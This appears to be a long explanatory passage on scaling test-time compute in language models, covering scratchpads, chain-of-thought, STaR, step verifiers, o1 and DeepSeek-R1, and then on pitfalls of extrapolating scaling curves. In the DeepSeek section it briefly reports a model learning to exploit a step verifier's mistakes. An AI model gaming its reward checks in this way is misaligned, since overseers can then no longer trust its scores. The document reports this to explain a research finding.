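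Sampling can also be faster, because a computer can generate many answers at once but has to write one long answer token by token. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that voting among parallel answers could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster than longer reasoning, although it used more tokens. Methods that revise one answer repeatedly do not have this advantage. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) lists delay and repeated work on related questions as remaining drawbacks of test-time compute, and proposes doing some of the computation before the questions arrive.

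Without a reliable way to check answers, selecting the right one is still the bottleneck. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers that a 2024 Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems. Voting, which selects the most common answer, was right for only 45% and had stopped improving by about 64 samples. It still did much better than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time.

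The gap also appears in newer models and outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (November 2026) tested four recent models on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. Picking the best of eight attempts every time would have raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points. The selection method used, which takes the most central of the eight positions, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. The right position was often among the eight, but usually as a rare outlier, which this method discards.

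## Longer reasoning before the answer, and the arrival of o1

When a model answers a question 100 times, each attempt starts from scratch. The model can instead use the extra computation to write one longer answer, where each step can build on earlier ones. By 2022, researchers had shown that large models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. But they had published very little on whether accuracy would keep rising as the reasoning grew longer, the trend that o1 made famous.

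### Why written steps help

A language model produces each token by passing data through a fixed stack of layers, so it does about the same amount of computation per token whether the question is easy or hard. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If it answers immediately, the first token of its answer comes from at most 96 sequential layers of computation. If it writes 100 tokens of working first, it goes through the stack 101 times. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the computation can be about 9,700 layers deep.

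The written tokens also store intermediate results. To add 29 and 57 on paper, a person adds 9 and 7, writes 6, carries 1, and then adds 2, 5 and 1. A model that writes down the carried 1 can look it up when it reaches the next digit, whereas one that answers directly has to do the whole calculation inside its layers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called these written steps a scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They also expected small numerical errors to be less likely to build up, because the model has to commit to a definite digit at each step.

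The improvement might instead have come from training, since worked examples contain more information than bare answers. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training did not help significantly, so the model apparently has to write out the steps when it answers.

### From exam solutions to scratchpads

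Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, were the first to solve mathematics problems through reasoning written in ordinary language. They collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written solution. About a third were questions in the style of graduate admissions exams, and paid online workers wrote the rest. Their system produced each solution word by word and could use built-in operations, such as multiplication, to calculate the numbers it needed.

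The system chose the correct answer from five options 36.4% of the time, while standard neural networks of the period did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. It could not learn the task without written solutions to guide it, because there were too many possible sequences of operations to search. Even with the solutions, it mostly solved problems that needed only one or two operations.

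Four years later, Nye and colleagues got further with Transformers, which they trained on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, and larger models did steadily better on unseen sums of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed even at the largest size tested. Evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of simple Python programs showed the same pattern.

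| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, a few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple programs, a few examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple programs, after training | 20% | 41.5% |

(The 26.5% reflects slightly more lenient marking.)

With programs written by people, the scratchpad helped only when the model had more training data. After training on 374 programming problems, the model predicted the output correctly for 10.3% of test problems when it answered directly, but only 5.1% with a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues then added 17,000 programs that a model had written. Direct answers fell to 5.1% correct, while scratchpad answers rose to 17.3%, and then to 26.6% with two more collections of code. As with Banko and Brill's grammar programs, researchers who ran only the small experiment would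 have chosen the wrong method.

None of this tested long reasoning, because the model could write at most 512 tokens, and the working fitted within that limit for only 212 of the 500 test problems. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

### Prompts that ask for the steps

Some users had already found that GPT-3 could do this without special training. In July 2020, people playing AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when they had a character explain each step. They shared transcripts of these exchanges but no measurements.

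In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of adding a few sentences of reasoning before each answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The model then wrote similar reasoning for the new question. The researchers used eight such examples for most mathematics tests and did not train the models further. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues used for their verifier.

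| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Models below about 10 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly, so anyone extrapolating from them would have concluded that written steps were harmful. For larger models, the benefit depended on how many steps the problem needed. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without reasoning, but reasoning raised its score on a set of multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%. On the algebra problems of Ling and colleagues it reached only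 35.8%, slightly below the specialised 2017 system, though it had seen four examples instead of 100,000.

To find out why the method worked, Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the model more computation but nowhere to store intermediate results. The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.4%, the same as with no reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The test with dots suggests that what the model writes matters as well as how much, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the dots added little computation and the model had never learned to use them.

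Two of the experiments by Wei and colleagues tested longer reasoning directly, with problems that needed more steps than the examples in the prompt. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. In the other, it had to join the last letters of the words in a name, after seeing examples with two words. The largest PaLM was almost always right on two-word names, and scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four. On both tasks, large models could solve problems longer than their examples, but less accurately.

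### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Prompting depends on what the model can already do. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a model's own reasoning to train it. Their method, whose name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every problem in a training set.
2. Keep the reasoning wherever the answer is right.
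3. For each problem the model got wrong, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, keep that reasoning too, but delete the hint.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, and use the result for the next round.

Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from the problems it fails, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that the loop approximates reinforcement learning. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The standard method samples some reasoning, then makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. Reasoning with a reward of 0 has no effect, just as if it were thrown away in step 2. They took the idea partly from expert iteration, a method from game-playing programs. Like AlphaGo Zero's training, expert iteration teaches a network to imitate the results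 of its own search.

The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. It scored 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, up from 60.0% when trained to answer directly. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J improved only from 5.8% to 10.7%. The older GPT-2 could not start the loop even on simple addition, because it produced almost no correct reasoning to learn from.

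Filtering by the final answer also lets bad reasoning through, particularly on multiple-choice questions where a random guess is right one time in five. STaR did not lengthen the reasoning. On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solutions a little over half the time, and when the numbers differed, it usually used fewer. STaR is a clear precursor of o1's training, but its results did not suggest that such training would produce reasoning thousands of tokens long.

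### Checking single steps

Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is also a problem for verifiers, because those trained only on final answers learn to approve it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore had people label individual steps. The OpenAI project produced 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition mathematics problems. People labeled each solution only up to its first mistake. To save effort, they were mostly shown solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current verifier, since it must have rated at least one step wrongly in each.

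The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 99% each give a score of 95%, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 19%.

When this step-trained verifier picked the best of many solutions, it chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than voting and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained verifier and 61.3% for voting. An earlier comparison by another group had found little difference between the two kinds of verifier, but it used easier problems and a weaker model. Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large step-trained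 verifier, and the ones trained on steps still did clearly better.

Human labels are expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists later methods that avoid them, such as generating many continuations from a given step in a solution and counting how many reach the right answer.

This work improved how solutions were selected but did not change the model that generated them. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning on that model, which they called "a natural next step". Hunter Lightman then joined the o1 project, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

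### What OpenAI announced, and what it left out

OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought. According to OpenAI's announcement, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. Earlier models had done these things only occasionally.

OpenAI's chart shows o1's accuracy on the AIME, the high-school mathematics exam, rising with the logarithm of both reinforcement-learning compute and test-time compute. The detailed results also allow a comparison with voting. (They give GPT-4o 9.3%, slightly less than the 12% in the main text.)

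| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview (an early version) | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Taking a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its score by 4 percentage points, while a single answer from o1 scored 65 points higher than one from GPT-4o. Older ways of using test-time compute still helped o1, which reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000 answers. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 informatics olympiad, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

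The gains were uneven. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 raised the physics score from 59.5% to 92.8%, but on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it raised the score only from 88.0% to 90.8%. People comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest on abstract visual puzzles, found only modest scores on those puzzles.

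OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the size of the model. The compute axes on its charts had no numbers, so outsiders could see that accuracy rose smoothly with compute but not how much compute a further gain would take. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI gave competition as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model on how its reasoning should look, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text.

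In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, a discussion that van Doorn (2024) opened on the day of the announcement, Jason Rute wrote that o1's approach was very reminiscent of what already worked for formal theorem proving, where programs combined search with reinforcement learning. *o1* (2024) quotes a forecast that Noam Brown made on the day of the announcement: "we aim for future versions to think for hours, days, even weeks".

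### What DeepSeek-R1 revealed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of a reasoning model called R1, along with a paper describing its training. The most informative experiment trained a variant called R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's pretrained model V3 and had no worked examples to imitate. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and fixed rules rewarded right answers and the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

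R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and voting raised it to 86.7%. Training did not reward longer answers, but they grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and the model began to recheck its work. The opposite happened with STaR. DeepSeek started from a far stronger model, used wrong answers as well as right ones, and gave the model no short solutions to copy. Any of these could explain the difference.

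DeepSeek also tried a verifier that checked individual reasoning steps and a tree search like the one in Go programs, but gave up on both. Steps were hard to define, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The tree search had too many possible continuations of the text to explore. So two of the most promising ideas of 2023 turned out to be unnecessary, at least for problems with answers that a rule can check. It remained unknown whether OpenAI had used them in o1.

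DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, because R1-Zero's reasoning tended to mix languages. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek then trained smaller models to imitate R1's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6%, while the same model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored only 47.0%. Both the quality of the starting model and having good reasoning to copy mattered.

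### What a reader could have foreseen at the end of 2022

Most of the ideas behind o1 were public by then. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as a clear next step. It would reward the model for right answers and let it learn how to use the scratchpad. STaR had shown a small version of this working. Repeated sampling had shown that models could reach many right answers they rarely gave on the first try, so training had correct attempts to reinforce. In games, training and search had each made the other stronger.

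At least one writer, the blogger Gwern, combined several of these ideas. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Gwern expected further gains from "inner monologue" and from training models on their own best outputs. Gwern also thought automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump, because language models could now combine written reasoning, tree search and growing computing power. But this was one guess in a long list, under the heading of wildcards. Gwern later described another prediction in the list, that large companies would not release such models directly, as the most important mistake.

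Forecasters lacked evidence about how the length of reasoning affected performance. Nearly all the experiments compared some reasoning with none, which gives two points rather than a curve. The scratchpads stopped at 512 tokens. Nye and colleagues proposed a reward that would have fallen as the scratchpad grew, because they wanted to keep scratchpads short.

There was also a good argument that long reasoning would fail. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and any mistake ruins the answer, 10 steps succeed 82% of the time, 100 steps 13% of the time, and 1,000 steps practically never. The argument doesn't hold if the model can notice and fix its mistakes, but nobody had shown that models could do this reliably. *LeanPRM* recounts that research from 2023 found models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey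 from December 2022, noted that large models still fell short on tasks requiring several steps.

Before o1, a well-informed reader could have identified reinforcement learning on written reasoning as one of the most promising directions, especially for mathematics and programming. Expecting accuracy to keep rising as answers grew to thousands of tokens would have required extrapolating from games to language. The prompting results are weak early signs of o1 because they showed that written steps help, and help larger models more, but not what happens when a model writes many times more steps.

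### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models have had extra training and write much more than their predecessors. The distinction matters because longer answers add to the cost of every question. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at different lengths, and an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point.

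Ord plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. He used the line to estimate what the model would score if it wrote only as much as the earlier model. He attributed the improvement at equal length to training, and the rest to the extra tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
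|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in the MATH collection | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers had up to 30 times as many tokens and so cost about 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier switched off the model's thinking mode and estimated that training and longer answers each accounted for about half of the gain. But even with the mode off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from length.

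One critic replied that the two models being compared may differ in ways other than reinforcement learning, and that one pair from one company is a narrow basis for a general law. Ord agreed that comparing several generations of models would be better, but outsiders lack the data. The same critic argued that long answers need not stay expensive, since developers can train the next model on them. DeepSeek's small models support this argument, as does a method in Snell's dissertation that trains a model to give directly the answers it had previously reached with a scratchpad.

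Another reader accepted that most of the gain came from longer answers but rejected Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. This reader also expected the rapid growth of reinforcement learning to be a one-time boost. Pretraining results from 2026 have since supported the reader's view that pretraining had not stalled.

Ord's figures are a good guide to what users pay for, but they don't establish what caused the improvement. The older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens well, and Ord notes that reinforcement learning taught the newer one to do so. The gain in the third column therefore required both reinforcement learning and the extra tokens.

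### How the trend has held since o1

OpenAI's chart was an early sign of o1's successor, o3, though it came too late to be one for o1 itself. When the company released o3 in April 2025, it reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning by another factor of ten and that performance had kept improving.

The same gain in accuracy takes a larger increase in training compute than in test-time compute. In his essay explaining the chart's "train-time compute", Ord compared the slopes of the chart's two panels and found that raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times the test-time compute, but roughly 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

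Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning had used so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress from scaling reinforcement learning could therefore be fast for a few years and then slow to the pace at which developers can increase their whole training budget.

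In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published the first large systematic study of how performance grows with reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off, rather than rising log-linearly without limit. Some training methods levelled off higher than others, but many of the details that researchers debate changed only how quickly a model reached its plateau. With a stable method, the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 hours. Researchers could therefore make forecasts for reinforcement learning similar to those OpenAI had made for GPT-4's pretraining, although a curve fitted to one method and one set of problems may not apply to others.

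Researchers disagree about what the training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in April 2025 that models trained this way did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but that the starting models had higher coverage, solving more problems when both had a few hundred attempts. A group at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer, and it solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The first result may therefore reflect short training runs more than a limit of the method.

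Brown's forecast about thinking time has largely come true. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. According to The Quantum Insider's article *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. If o1 typically thought for half a minute, this run lasted several thousand times as long.

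A research system that runs for three days can divide its work among many shorter attempts and check the results between them, so three days of running time doesn't necessarily mean one chain of thought three days long. A single success also doesn't show how the chance of finding a proof grows with time. Measuring that would require running the same system on many open problems and recording how many it had solved after an hour, a day and a week.

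## How a fitted curve can mislead

Suppose a classifier gets 40% of test examples wrong after training on one unit of data, 25% after ten units and 17.5% after 100. A power law with an error floor of 10% fits these results exactly, because the error above the floor halves at each step, from 30 points to 15 to 7.5. A power law with no floor, drawn through the first and last results, misses the middle one by only 1.5 points.

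| Units of data | Error with a 10% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 26.5% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| 1 million | 10.5% | 3.3% |

At a million units, the first curve predicts about three times as many errors as the second. But a small test set may not be enough to choose between them. With 1,000 test examples, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 25% up or down by about 1.4 points, which is almost as large as the gap between the curves at ten units.

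The estimated floor is just as sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the middle result had been 24%, the fitted floor would be 13.1% and the prediction for a million units 13.2%. If it had been 26%, the floor would be 4.4% and the prediction 6.1%. Each of these curves passes exactly through its three points, because a formula with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three falling measurements. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right. Cortes and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using the training error.

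Viering and Loog recommend fitting the formula to some of the points on a learning curve and testing it on the rest, as with any other data. In the example, a measurement at 1,000 units would help a great deal, since the two curves are more than two points apart there. They also recommend trying several formulas. In one study they review, at least one formula fitted well on 86 of the 121 data sets. An exponential curve, which approaches its floor much faster than a power law, was best on 64 of these, and a power law with a floor on only 13. However, that study checked the fit only on the points used for fitting. Studies that tested extrapolation have tended to favour the power law with a floor.

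Most methods also report a single best curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. In the example, a forecast of 6% to 13% would reflect that uncertainty better than 10.5%.

### Curves that cross

Even an accurate curve for one method doesn't show whether another method will overtake it. Two power laws with different exponents and no error floors always cross somewhere. Suppose method A makes half as many errors as method B at one unit of data, but A's exponent is 0.2 and B's is 0.3. B catches up at about 1,000 units, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. If B's exponent were 0.25, B would need about a million units to catch up.

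In one example, from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained two English-Spanish translation systems on amounts of text ranging from 0.4 million to 386 million English words, paired with Spanish translations. One was a neural network, and the other was a phrase-based system, the older statistical kind that assembles a translation from short word sequences. The table shows their BLEU scores, where higher is better.

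| English words in the training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The curves crossed at about 15 million words. When trained on the smallest amount of text, the neural system turned a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 16 times as much text, it mistranslated "Republican" as "Syrian", and with 32 times as much, it translated the headline correctly.

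Anyone who compared the two methods only at 0.4 million words would have rejected the neural system, which eventually won. Comparing them at several data sizes would have shown that the neural system was improving faster. Between the first two rows of the table, it gained about 4 points per doubling of the data, while the phrase-based system gained about 1.4.

The crossing point depended on how the neural system was tuned, though. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) argued that Koehn and Knowles had used settings suited to large data sets at every size. They repeated the comparison for German and English with 100,000 to 3.2 million words. With settings like the original ones, the neural system scored 0.0 at the smallest size, against 15.9 for the phrase-based system. A smaller vocabulary, more aggressive dropout and other changes raised the neural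 score to 16.6, just ahead of the phrase-based system, and the tuned neural system also led at every larger size they tested. Much of the neural system's apparent need for data came from poor tuning, so a fair comparison has to retune each method at each size.

Crossing curves are common outside translation too. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, which are more flexible. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets, with logistic regression better on small samples and decision trees better on large ones. In another comparison, of naive Bayes and logistic regression, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 data sets. More might have crossed at sample sizes beyond those measured.

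### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Someone can forecast a language model's loss accurately and still know little about what the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 billion or more did substantially better.

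A flat curve can also lead researchers to the wrong diagnosis. The full-sized GPT-3, given one example in its prompt, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters without any such redesign.

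In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer, which earns credit only if every digit is right. If each digit has an independent chance p of being right, the expected score is p⁵. The table shows an invented family of models whose loss per digit halves with each tenfold increase in size, with p equal to e^(−loss).

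| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | All five right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The models improve steadily, but someone who checked only whole answers would see almost no correct ones from the first two models and then a rapid rise. A small test makes the rise look even sharper, because with 100 questions the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one might too.

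Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models' scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abrupt improvements that others had identified occurred under just two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer and a correct multiple-choice selection. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some of the multiple-choice tests, but these disappeared under a score that included the probability given to each option.

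Jason Wei, lead author of the paper on emergent abilities, disagreed. He argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. On at least one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact score will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

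In the invented example, a forecaster who measured a loss of 1.6 and then 0.8 could extrapolate to 0.2 for the model with 100 billion parameters, and calculate a score of e^(−5 × 0.2), or 37%. On real tasks, this works only if the loss falls smoothly and the link between loss and score is known. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different digits are not independent, so the link is only approximate even in arithmetic.

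Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a second reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four tasks were two sets of exam questions and school mathematics problems in two languages. On these, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

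On the exam questions, the flat stretch remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to models trained on different data, because loss depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. Its usefulness is also limited because nobody could have known it before some model crossed it.

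In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the sudden appearance of these abilities as contested. The scoring explanation is convincing for long exact answers but weaker for exams. In both cases, a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that the score also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. (The remaining probability goes to text outside the options.) The larger model chooses the wrong answer, even though it is better than the smaller model at predicting the right one.

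In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of score matters, using five families of models and 12 tests. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute, with a correlation of 1 meaning that the score always rose when compute rose. On a test of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only 40% did when the score was that answer's probability relative to the other options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further. A smoother score based on the same options did not restore it, because that score also depended on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

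### How often task scores follow a simple curve

A downstream scaling law predicts a model's accuracy on a particular task, usually from its loss during training. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found such laws reliable. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

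The result for a task can depend on the experiment, so the 39% is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another group. Performance on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Performance on a group of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one set of experiments, because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but rose in the other. Some of the irregular curves might therefore become regular with larger models or more careful measurement, but a forecaster who has only small models can't tell which ones.

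In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the predictions by replacing the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks as it progressed. The network uses the first 20% of a new run to predict the task scores for the rest. It also receives the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual words, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different things.

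The network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the formula received the true future loss. The network also worked on model families it had not been trained on. It correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with roughly 64% for the formula and 50% by chance.

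This is an improvement, but the task is easier than predicting a much larger model from small ones. The network mostly forecasts runs already in progress, extending them by a factor of five, and the largest models in the test had 12 billion parameters. Much of its advantage came from having the earlier scores as input. A version given no loss data still beat the formula on nine of the ten main tests.

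### Breaks in the curve

A straight line on logarithmic axes can also bend. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

error = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the input and a is the floor. When x is much smaller than d, the second bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the change is. A positive c₁ means progress speeds up after the break, and a negative c₁ means it slows or even reverses. An ordinary power law can't describe a reversal such as double descent, in which a growing network's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again.

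Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken power law and four simpler formulas to the early part of many curves, then compared how well each predicted the rest. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. However, with one break it has six constants, compared with three for an ordinary power law with a floor, so it needs more data to fit. When Hu and colleagues used the broken power law to predict task scores from loss, it did worse than the S-shaped formula on six of their ten main tests.

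The formula also can't predict a break from data that end before it begins. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp improvement at around 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples. The results up to 300 examples would have given little sign of the improvement.

Even language-model loss, the most regular quantity in the field, may bend slightly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted it with a floor plus two power laws in training compute:

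loss = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

If both terms are positive, the one with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other eventually dominates. A single power law fitted to small runs would then overestimate how well large runs perform. With four-digit addition, by contrast, it would have underestimated their performance.

### Tasks that get worse with scale

On some tasks, larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a contest they ran to find such tasks. They tested entries on models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

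In one task, the model has to repeat a sentence with a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it. Another task redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining, even when the prompt contradicts it. Other tasks contain an easier problem that the model could mistake for the real one, encourage the model to imitate faulty human reasoning, or include correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

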